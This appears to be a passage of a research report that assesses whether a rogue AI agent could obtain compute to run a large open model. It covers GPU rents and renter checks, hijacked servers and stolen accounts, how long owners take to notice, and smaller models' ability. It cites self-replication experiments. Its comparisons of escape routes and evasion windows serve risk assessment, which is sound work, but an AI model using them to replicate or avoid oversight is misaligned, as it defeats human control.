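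Market prices moved even more sharply. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found that B200 rents on the Ornn index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. Part of that rise was a recovery, since H100 and B200 prices had fallen to about 23 per cent below their January level at the low point of the first quarter, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). By October, H200 rents had risen 160 per cent since January and B200 rents 120 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The Russian article gives 143 and 111 per cent from the same Ornn data. The 143 may come from confusing two measures, because Asianet Newsable reports 143 per cent as the most that any GPU's price exceeded its expected value after depreciation.

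Epoch AI's researchers attribute the rise to demand growing faster than supply. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises their estimate that the number of tokens the world's hardware could generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* puts demand at somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The range is wide partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind that demand are. Epoch AI expects the shortage to be worst for agents working with long histories, as a rogue agent would. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

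### Finding a free node

Listed prices don't show whether GPUs are available to rent. SemiAnalysis marks on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026, yet its average H100 price fell only from $2.83 to $2.80 between February and March.

On 5 November, Sarı could confirm that 10 per cent of B300 listings and 15 per cent of B200 listings were available, compared with 57 per cent for the RTX 4090 gaming card. The real shares are probably higher, because listings with unknown stock count as unavailable. Even so, the hardware K3 needs seems to be the hardest to get.

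AWS also lets customers book between one and 64 nodes up to eight weeks ahead, for up to six months (AWS, 2026). The shortest booking is one day, according to ITPro. A day on eight B300s costs about $2,700, paid in advance, and AWS guarantees the capacity for the booked time.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. But SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find large groups of GPUs, and finding a single node is much easier.

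### Three monthly bills

A month has about 730 hours. Each cell gives the price per hour and then per month.

| Model | GPUs | Median of many providers | AWS, reserved | CoreWeave, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 | $75 / $54,000 | $112 / $82,000 | $150 / $110,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 B200 | $128 / $93,000 | $198 / $144,000 | $230 / $168,000 |
| GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Muse Spark Open | 8 H200 | $37 / $27,000 | $48–55 / $35,000–40,000 | $65 / $48,000 |

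B300s cost more per GPU than B200s, but running K3 on eight B300s is much cheaper than running it on sixteen B200s. Two H200 nodes could also hold K3 for about $74 an hour at median prices, almost the same as one B300 node, but they would run it far more slowly.

Compressing K3 lowers the rental cost. The 861 GB version would fit on one H200 node, which would halve the rent. Unsloth's 594 GB version ran on four B200s, which would cost about $32 an hour. Both versions lose some of K3's quality.

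For the third row, the cloud company Akamai has an even cheaper option. It rents eight RTX PRO 6000 cards with 768 GB of memory in total for $24 an hour, or $17,500 a month, according to its *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*. That is enough memory for a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 or Muse Spark Open, though these cards exchange data more slowly than the GPUs in an H200 node. The two 512 GB Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open cost as much as renting an H200 node for seven weeks at the median price.

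### What each token costs

The hourly price and the measured speed give the cost of a token:

cost per million tokens written = rent per hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

The speeds below are the vLLM and NVIDIA measurements described earlier. NVIDIA's two rows are for agents that read 160 tokens for every token they write.

| Kimi K3 | Tokens written per second | Cost per million at the median rent | Cost per million at CoreWeave |
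|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300, one user | 111 | $187 | $376 |
| 8 B300, one user, with a draft model | 331 | $63 | $126 |
| 16 B200, seven agents | 320 | $111 | $200 |
| 8 B300, 18 agents, with a draft model | 728 | $28 | $57 |
| B300s in vLLM's high-throughput tests | over 2,000 per GPU | under $1.30 | under $2.62 |

The last row is so much cheaper partly because the work is different. In the agent tests, the GPUs spend much of their time reading prompts, and they have to generate more than 50 tokens a second for each agent.

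These figures are hard to compare with a host's prices, because hosts also charge for the tokens that a model reads. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, at $1.54 per million tokens, apparently an average over reading and writing. Each step in NVIDIA's agent test has 64,400 input and output tokens, all of which a host would bill. At 728 written tokens a second, the node completes about 1.8 steps a second, or 422 million input and output tokens an hour. A busy rented node therefore costs $0.18 per million tokens at the median rent and $0.36 at CoreWeave's price, both much less than a host charges.

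An agent using a node alone does not get this saving. A coding task with fifty steps would cost about $5 at $1.54 per million tokens. At the pace of NVIDIA's test, the task would take about eight minutes, and a B300 node costs about $10 for that long at the median rent. If 18 agents shared the node, each would pay about 57 cents for the same task.

The smaller models are cheaper, whether bought by the token or run on rented hardware. Artificial Analysis lists host prices of $0.90 per million tokens for GLM-5.3 and $0.18 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The best published figure for running a model of this size is for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*. On B300s, it costs $0.08 per million tokens if each user gets 93 tokens a second and $0.60 if each gets 231. These costs assume $2.26 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis' estimate for a large cloud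 that owns the chips. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* puts the retail rental price at $3.00 per GPU-hour, about a third of the median that Sarı found in November. At that median, the two costs rise to $0.33 and $2.47. The lower one is still below the $0.90 host price for GLM-5.3, but only if at least 75 or so users keep the node busy.

Larger machines would lower the cost further. SemiAnalysis finds that a 72-GPU GB200 rack halves the cost of running R1 at 93 tokens a second. AWS rents such racks for $762 an hour, or half a rack for $381 an hour, which is about $278,000 a month. Both options are cheaper per GPU than a B200 node from AWS.

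### How many agents have to share a node

Renting beats buying tokens once enough agents share the node:

agents needed = rent per hour ÷ what one agent would pay a host per hour

In NVIDIA's test, each of the 18 agents completes about 364 steps an hour. At $1.54 per million tokens, a host would charge about $36 an hour for each agent. That is probably too high, since most of what an agent sends is text the host has already processed, and hosts usually charge much less for that. Real agents also pay a host nothing while they wait for commands to finish. The table shows how these assumptions affect the number of agents needed for K3 on eight B300s.

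| Assumption | Median rent | AWS, reserved | CoreWeave, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full $1.54, agents never wait | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Half that price, agents never wait | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Half that price, agents wait half the time | 9 | 13 | 17 |

All of these fit on the node. On sixteen B200s, K3 would need four of the seven agents in NVIDIA's test at the median rent and the full token price, or six at CoreWeave's rent.

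Renting an H200 node to run GLM-5.3 becomes cheaper than buying tokens with two agents at the median rent, or four at CoreWeave's, if the agents never wait and the node can keep up with them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tokens are so cheap that it would take nine agents, or sixteen at CoreWeave. For a single agent, buying tokens is cheaper whichever of these models it uses.

The main reason to rent hardware anyway is control over the model. An agent that buys tokens never has the weights. The host runs the model, can read every request and can close the account, leaving the agent unable to run until it has another host. Artificial Analysis lists 18 hosting options for K3.1 Pro, so one closed account would not necessarily end the agent's access. In the terms of AISI's *RepliBench*, though, an agent that buys tokens has not replicated, because it controls no copy of the model.

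The company renting out a node can also switch it off. The agent would then need only another node to continue, because it can keep a copy of the weights elsewhere or download them again. Buying tokens takes much less money to start, because there is no $75-an-hour minimum.

### What a renter has to provide

Akamai requires a valid credit card linked to the account, which is an indirect identity check because a bank has usually verified the cardholder. Customers can sign up directly for its smaller GPUs, but for the RTX PRO 6000 the price list has a button to request access. Akamai suggests that new customers who want a GPU contact its staff, who can review the account and help set it up.

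Large clouds generally set a quota on how many GPUs of each type an account may run. New accounts often start with a quota at or near zero for the most powerful GPUs and have to request an increase, which a person may review. CoreWeave posts a price for B300 nodes but asks customers to contact its sales team about GB300 racks.

Marketplaces tend to require less from customers. Vast.ai offers ready-made software for K3 on its rented machines and advertises that customers can start "in minutes". Its page on K3 mentions no minimum contract. The owners of the machines set their own terms, and few have eight B300s.

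Longer contracts need more money and usually involve negotiation. SemiAnalysis gives 25 per cent as the typical prepayment for H100 contracts of three months or more. The median reserved price of a B300 is $5.02 an hour, a little over half the on-demand price. At that price, a three-month contract for one node would cost about $88,000, and a 25 per cent prepayment would be $22,000.

Governments require few of these checks. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities. Providers would have collected names, addresses and payment details, and reported foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider can tell which customers are foreign only by checking all of them, so the rule would have affected Americans too. The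 department does not seem to have issued a final version. Most checks on renters today are therefore the provider's own choice, or come from its bank, sanctions law or export controls.

Chipmakers can impose conditions too. According to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, NVIDIA has told its cloud partners that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. It reportedly gave the instruction verbally, and it applies only to new deals. NVIDIA has neither confirmed nor denied it. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners must also install NVIDIA's tracking software. These measures are aimed at Chinese companies, but a provider has to know who its customers are to work out what share of its services goes to Chinese firms.

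### Money, identity or supply

Money may be the main limit, because one copy of K3 costs at least $54,000 a month at median prices, and few people or programs without an employer have that much to spend. Rents have also risen sharply within a year, and if Epoch AI is right about demand, they may keep rising. But the cost per agent is much lower when enough agents share a node to fill it. With 18 agents, each would have to earn about $4 an hour to cover the median rent, or $8 at CoreWeave, while a lone agent would have to earn $75 to $150. Money is therefore a much lower barrier for a group that already has paid work than for the first agent.

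The evidence that identity and supply limit access comes from rich customers such as Moonshot. Its talks to rent 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe came after the White House said the company had used restricted chips through a facility in Thailand. A source told CNBC that one proposal would have required Moonshot to pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. A server rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. But the restrictions mostly raised prices and caused delays, and Chinese companies kept renting. These deals also involve thousands of GPUs and attract attention from governments. No comparable obstacles to renting a single node have come to light.

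For a short run on one node, money seems to be a smaller problem than access. A day costs $2,700, which is less than many people's credit card limit, but it would be harder to get an account approved for eight B300s and find a free node that day. Buying tokens from a hosting provider avoids both problems but makes the buyer dependent on the provider. Money becomes a bigger problem as the number of copies grows. A hundred nodes running K3 would cost $5.4 million to $11 million a month, and a customer of that size would normally have to go through a sales team and sign a contract.

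## What hardware do hijacked machines offer?

An agent that hijacked a machine would not have to pay rent or pass an identity check. Criminals have hijacked GPU servers for years, and security researchers have published some details of the hardware. Researchers have also counted the model servers that owners leave open to the internet. Almost all the machines they found are far smaller than the node Kimi K3 needs, but neither kind of evidence covers the largest machines well.

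### GPU servers that miners took over

According to the security company Trend Micro, the most common motive by far for hijacking GPUs in the cloud is to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital coins by doing large amounts of arithmetic. An older Trend Micro paper reports that intruders rarely get cloud machines with GPUs, so much of the mining runs on ordinary processors.

One cryptomining campaign targeted clusters, groups of servers that share AI work. OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet* dates its first wave from September 2023 to March 2024. Different attackers later began a second wave. According to CyberScoop, they looked for NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for $3 to $4 an hour. The security company Oligo found more than 200,000 installations of Ray, the cluster software the campaign exploited,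 that were reachable from the internet, ten times as many as before. That figure counts exposed installations, whether or not they were hijacked, and many may have no GPU.

The A100 comes with 40 or 80 GB of memory. K3 would need 32 of the 80 GB version, since Hyperstack used 32 H100s, which have the same amount of memory. Some clusters have that many GPUs on a fast network, but they would still run K3 slowly. The A100 is a generation older than the H200, and 32 H200s served only four agents at once in NVIDIA's test.

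In November 2025, intruders got into a company's AWS account and tried to start GPU nodes, according to SC Media, citing the security firm Sysdig. SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin* reports five failed attempts to start a P5, a type of node that usually has eight H100s. The intruders then settled for a smaller type, the p4d.24xlarge, which costs about $32.77 an hour according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) estimates that the node would have cost the company $23,600 a month if nobody had noticed.

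A p4d.24xlarge has eight 40 GB A100s, or 320 GB in total. That is enough for a 2-bit version of GLM-5.3 (239 GB) but only a fifth of the size of K3's weights. K3 as released needs four P5 nodes, and the intruders could not start even one. The attempts may have failed because the account had a quota or AWS had no free node. People who rent GPUs legitimately face both obstacles too.

### What open model servers run

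Many people run models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program, and some leave the server open to anyone on the internet, often by mistake. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only about 13,250 on an average day, because the set of exposed addresses changes constantly.

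The most common model on these servers was the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, a 271 MB download. K3's download is about 5,800 times as large. The other popular models were mostly versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral that run on a home computer.

SentinelLABS' *Silent Brothers*, a joint survey with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 open Ollama servers over 293 days. Models of 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26 per cent of the servers. Of the formats in the survey, 72 per cent were 4-bit and 19 per cent were 16-bit. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M appeared on 48 per cent of the servers. At that precision, a model of 8 to 14 billion parameters takes roughly 5 to 8 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

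Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) measured the memory used by models running on open servers on one day in September 2025. Censys found 21,100 open servers but excluded about half because they looked like decoys that security researchers had set up to attract intruders. The table groups the results for the remaining 10,600.

| Memory used by the model | Share of running models | A model of about that size |
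|---|---|---|
| under 10 GB | 87.4% | 14 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| 10–50 GB | 11.4% | 70 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| 50–100 GB | 0.80% | 120 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| 100–200 GB | 0.12% | 120 billion parameters at 8 bits |
| 200–500 GB | 0.16% | DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits |
| over 500 GB | 0.07% | DeepSeek-R1 as released |

If each server ran one model, about seven servers worldwide were running a model larger than 500 GB, and about 17 were running one of 200 to 500 GB. Some of those may have been decoys that Censys missed. Ollama can keep a model in ordinary system memory, so a server running a 500 GB model may not have had 500 GB of GPU memory. Only about 1,500 of the 10,600 servers answered at least one of Censys's two test questions.

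Later counts are similar. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found about 12,000 open servers in February 2026. Its example of a demanding server runs Llama 3.3, which takes 42 GB of GPU memory. Some servers had more than 30 models on disk, totaling hundreds of gigabytes, but a server needs only enough memory for the models it is running.

The surveys could miss large machines in two ways. A small model may be running on a large machine, so model sizes show only the minimum memory a server could have. And people who own eight-GPU nodes usually run vLLM or SGLang instead of Ollama. Xu and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to such programs. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted much more widely and found 320,012 public addresses at which a model service answered, about 112,000 of them in the United States. But many of these appear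 to belong to small cloud companies, universities and hobbyists, and the count does not show which GPUs they use. Nobody seems to have published a count of open B300 or MI355X nodes.

Pooling the small servers would not help much. If all 10,600 had 10 GB to spare, their combined memory could hold 68 copies of K3. But an average layer of K3 takes about 17 GB, so no server could hold even one layer, and machines chained together over the internet generate only a token or two a second.

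### The machines in the replication experiments

Researchers have also tested whether a model can copy itself to another machine and start the copy. The experiments show how little hardware a small model needs, but not how easily an agent could find that hardware, because the researchers supplied the machines.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models with 1.7 to 123 billion parameters at Fudan University in Shanghai. Eleven of the models copied themselves at least once in ten attempts. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, and the researchers note that models of this size can run on a personal computer. Such a model needs about 30 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, or about 9 GB at 4 bits. The original and the copy ran in separate environments on the same physical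 server, and the model already had access to its destination.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used larger models. It was published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities. The largest model was Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active. Its weights take about 119 GB, or nearly 8 bits per parameter, and it ran on two H100s that rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. The study also used Claude and GPT models as agents, which copied Qwen's weights because they cannot copy their own.

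In one test, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB GPU. The 27-billion-parameter model started on the first and had working copies on the other three after 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers say that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding one would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They expect this to become easier as capable models get smaller and GPU servers become more common.

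*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a contained experiment at the University of Toronto. The researchers chose a model that fits on one GPU (an A100 with 80 GB, according to Clark) because larger models need too much computing power. Machines with a GPU ran the model for machines without one.

The table sets the hardware from the surveys, the AWS case and the Palisade study beside the smallest node for K3.

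| Machine | GPU memory | A model it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Typical open Ollama server | 10 GB or less in use | 8 to 14 billion parameters at 4 bits |
| One A100 (Palisade) | 80 GB | Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters, at 16 bits |
| Two H100s (Palisade) | 160 GB | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters, at 8 bits |
| AWS p4d that intruders started | 320 GB | GLM-5.3 at about 2 bits |
| AWS P5 that they could not start | 640 GB | GLM-5.3 at 4 bits |
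| Eight B300s | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3 as released |

A model of K3's size would need sixteen times as many H100s as Palisade's largest model, all in the same building.

### Would the owner notice?

Several experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the Palisade result matters much yet. They argued that moving a model's hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would look suspicious. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He expects criminals to use AI agents for ordinary attacks long before a leading model spreads by itself.

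Air and colleagues respond to the concern about traffic by noting that large model downloads are routine on machines used for AI. They add that each of their copies took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. This is fairly convincing for K3, because a company that owns a node of B300s probably downloads models of K3's size (1,561 GB) for its own use. Such a download would stand out on an ordinary office network, but that network would have no B300s.

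The hardware needed is a bigger problem for the agents than the size of the download, but they might not all need their own copy of the model. An agent's own program needs hardly any hardware if it can send its requests to a model elsewhere, so a few large servers could support many agents. In NVIDIA's test, one eight-GPU node running K3 served 18 agents at about 56 tokens a second each. At that rate, a thousand agents would need about 56 nodes, and a group of 50 would need three.

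This reply depends on how long strangers could keep using a server and how easily its owner would notice. There is no direct evidence for servers of this size, so we have to rely on the mining cases and the open Ollama servers.

Access to most machines would be short. Half the addresses in the year-long scan appeared on five days or fewer, and 26.4 per cent appeared on only one, but 10.3 per cent appeared on at least 90 days. SentinelLABS also found a stable group of about 5,000 servers that were reachable 87 per cent of the time on average. These figures measure how long owners left servers open, not how long a stranger could put a heavy load on them. They may also understate how long the machines stayed online, because a server's address can change.

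Short access is less of a problem for a miner than for an agent. Trend Micro says that even a few hours on a hijacked machine can be profitable for mining. An agent would spend those hours downloading K3, which takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit a second, and the first start takes tens of minutes more. If the owner took ten days to notice, setup would take up only about 2 per cent of that time. Replacing the server would be harder. At ten days per node, keeping one copy of K3 running for a year would take about 36 nodes, one after another. Censys' figures suggest that only about seven open Ollama servers were running a model larger than 500 GB on the day of its scan.

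K3 would also be harder to overlook than a mining program. In the second wave of the cluster campaign, the miners typically used about 60 per cent of a machine's processor and GPU capacity, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Some owners evidently tolerated this for a while or did not check. Mining usually needs little GPU memory, so the owner's programs can often keep running beside it. But K3's weights fill more than two thirds of each B300's memory while the model is loaded, even when no agent is using it. An owner who then tried to start another large model would get an out-of-memory error.

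Few owners would leave a B300 node idle at current rents. A node rented through a hijacked cloud account would show up on the bill. AWS charges $142 an hour for eight B300s on demand, or about $104,000 a month, more than four times the bill in the November 2025 case.

A few hijacked servers could run K3 for dozens of agents for days, if the agents could find such servers, but the mining cases give little reason to expect that access to last. Nobody seems to have documented anyone running a trillion-parameter model on someone else's GPUs without permission. Hijacking is a much more plausible way to run models that fit on one or two GPUs, because many more machines are suitable and a single A100 is easier to overlook than a whole node.

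### Stolen accounts give tokens but no machine

Reports about hijacked AI resources often mix hijacked GPU servers with hijacked accounts at model providers. An attacker who takes over a server can run any model that fits on it. Taking over an account, which security researchers call LLMjacking, only lets the attacker send requests to the models the provider hosts, without access to the weights or control of a machine.

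The intruders in the November 2025 case started the p4d node and also used the company's account to send requests to models on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Security Boulevard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 among those models. R1 takes about 671 GB as released, more than twice the node's GPU memory. The intruders could therefore use a larger model through the account than the hijacked node could have run at full quality, and they didn't have to download or set up anything.

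In July 2026, the security company Darktrace described a hijacked server that passed requests to models hosted on Amazon Bedrock but did not run them itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026). The intruders used the server to mine cryptocurrency.

Rogue agents using a stolen account would depend on the provider as much as if they had bought their own. Heavy use would also show up on the owner's bill. At up to $36 an hour each, four busy agents using K3.1 Pro could cost the owner as much as a whole B300 node on AWS.

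## How much ability is lost by running a smaller model instead?

One or two GPUs are much easier to buy, rent or hijack than a node of eight B300s, but an agent that uses them has to run a smaller model. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, scores models on its Progress Index. The table shows the top of its November 2026 list of large open models, with each model's best score.

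| Model | Total / active parameters | Progress Index | Weights at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 341 | ~1,561 GB |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 774B / 50B | 327 | ~420 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October update | 552B / 16B | 324 | ~300 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753B / 40B | 323 | ~410 GB |
| Ling 3.1 Flash (InclusionAI) | 560B / 25B | 322 | ~300 GB |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1T / 42B | 321 | ~540 GB |
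| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180B / 6B | 320 | ~97 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B / 18B | 319 | ~170 GB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4T / 95B | 318 | ~1,300 GB |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428B / 23B | 318 | ~230 GB |

The last column is the parameter count multiplied by 0.54 bytes, which Epoch AI treats as typical of 4-bit files. Real files can be larger, such as Unsloth's 4-bit GLM-5.3, which takes 467 GB. The K3.1 Pro figure assumes that Moonshot stored it like K3.

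Apart from K3.1 Pro, all these models score within 9 points of each other, although the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 2 points higher than Alibaba's own 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 are not on the list, so they either scored below 318 or had no score yet.

### How large is a gap of 20 points?

Artificial Analysis calculates the Progress Index with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its own index, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test from all the results at once. In its standard form:

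expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s is larger for tests that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A lead in ability raises a model's score a lot on a test near the models' level, and hardly at all on one that is far too easy or too hard for both. Because the method accounts for difficulty, Artificial Analysis can replace old tests with harder ones and still compare models from different years.

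The points have no natural unit, but comparing a reasoning model's scores at different effort settings, which control how much it writes to itself before answering, gives some idea of their size. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 at its highest effort, 290 at medium, 283 at low and 262 with reasoning turned off. The difference between the highest and low effort is therefore 20 points. An operator with slow hardware may not have time for the highest setting and would then have to accept a lower score.

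Twenty points is about two months of progress for the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, at their pace from September to December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score in early September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December, 31 points higher. These figures come from Raschka's tracking of how far each open model was behind the closed ones, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of a report on the news site Gigazine. Raschka uses a fixed early version of the index that gives K3.1 Pro 337 instead of 341, so a difference of a few points means little.

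### Do other indices agree?

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests that uses a different scale from the Progress Index. In the October version, K3.1 Pro scores 46, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 both score 32 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The order is the same as on the Progress Index, but K3.1 Pro's lead looks much larger.

K3.1 Pro's lead depends on the kind of task. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, and a task counts only if it passes every check. K3.1 Pro completes 34 per cent of them and V4.1 Flash 13 per cent, while most open models score under 10 per cent. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. V4.1 Flash has the highest score of any open model on it, at 28 per cent, so the much larger K3.1 Pro is no better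 at this kind of coding.

Both indices come from the same company and share some tests, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more independent check. Epoch AI published scores up to May 2026, which cover the previous generation of models.

| Model | Total parameters | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T | 151.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | not listed | 149.9 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 146.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 397B | 146.1 |
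| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35B | 144.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 140.8 |

On the ECI, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model scores about one point below a Qwen model with eleven times as many parameters, and less than two points below GLM-5. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is about ten points wide, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable. But the ECI supports the main finding of the Progress Index, that newer small models come close to much larger ones and beat older models several times their size.

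### The best model for each kind of machine

The table lists the highest-scoring open model that each kind of machine can hold without compression below 4 bits.

| Machine | Best open model | Progress Index | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card with 8 GB | K2 Horizon 7B | 263 | ~4 GB at 4 bits |
| Gaming card with 24 or 32 GB | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 | ~18 GB at 4 bits |
| Desktop with 128 GB of unified memory | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 | ~97 GB at 4 bits |
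| Mac Studio with 512 GB | Hy4 | 327 | 420–490 GB at 4 bits |
| One node of eight H200s or B200s | Hy4 | 327 | ~774 GB at 8 bits |
| One node of eight B300s, or two older nodes | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | ~1,561 GB |

Moving from a model that runs on a good gaming card to one that runs on a B300 node takes almost 90 times as much memory for the weights and raises the score by 35 points. The only listed model that might need several of the newest nodes is Qwen3.8 at 8 bits, which scores lower than models that run on a desktop.

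A desktop with 64 GB has little advantage over one with a 32 GB card. The best model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scores only 284. The desktop's owner would get better results from Nanbeige4.3-33B at 8 bits.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next suits a 128 GB machine especially well because it has only 6 billion active parameters. At 4 bits, it reads at least 3.2 GB of weights per token, so the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's DGX Spark would allow up to about 84 tokens a second, compared with about 19 for the dense Qwen3.8 27B. Artificial Analysis's count of 180 billion parameters may not include Flash-Next's 51-billion-parameter lookup table. If so, the weights would take about 125 GB with the table and nearly fill the machine, unless the operator kept the table on disk.

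These scores probably overstate what people get at home. Artificial Analysis mostly tests models through hosting companies, usually at higher precision than the 4-bit files that desktops run. However, 4-bit rounding did little harm to large models in the tests described earlier. Long histories are a bigger problem for gaming cards. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text on such a card. At that rate, an agent's 100,000-token history would take about 80 GiB. Many newer models have much smaller caches, but a small model that fits easily on the card may still run out of memory during a long task.

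The smallest models have improved a great deal. K2 Horizon 3.7B scores 242 in Artificial Analysis' *極小オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(≤4B)*, slightly above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, which has over 30 times as many parameters. K2 Horizon 7B, also from the Institute of Foundation Models, scores 263, about level with Qwen3.5 122B, the largest model that copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment, which needed two H100s. The index does not test replication, so similar scores do not mean that K2 Horizon 7B could repeat the experiment.

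### How long consumer hardware takes to catch up

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It calculated that, with 4-bit weights, a short text and 2 GiB of overhead, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 could hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 one of about 40 billion. It then fitted one straight line to the top scores of these small models over time and another to those of the frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

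| Benchmark | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (2025 version) | a mixture of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | users' votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

For example, in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent seven months later, in July 2025.

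Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since developers cannot train on the answers to a vote, though voters also reward style. The 2025 Intelligence Index included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the short lags on these three measures are not independent evidence. However, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in GPU memory. Allowing offloading or heavier compression would probably have shortened the lag a little, but with slower models or worse output.

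In a newer comparison from April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that two open models with under 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5 at medium or low effort. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months before Gemma 4. Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort on agent tasks, 55 to 46, but scored −42 against −10 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. Smaller models presumably have less room to store facts. An agent with web access can look up some of the missing facts, but it first has to recognise that it doesn't know them.

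No one seems to have repeated Epoch AI's full calculation for late 2026, but the Progress Index allows a guess. Nanbeige4.3-33B is 35 points behind K3.1 Pro, which was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in December. If the best closed models gain about ten points a month, as they did that autumn, the best model for a gaming card is six or seven months behind them. That is close to the 2025 result, but the guess relies on a rate of progress from only three months.

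### How far the best open models trail the closed ones

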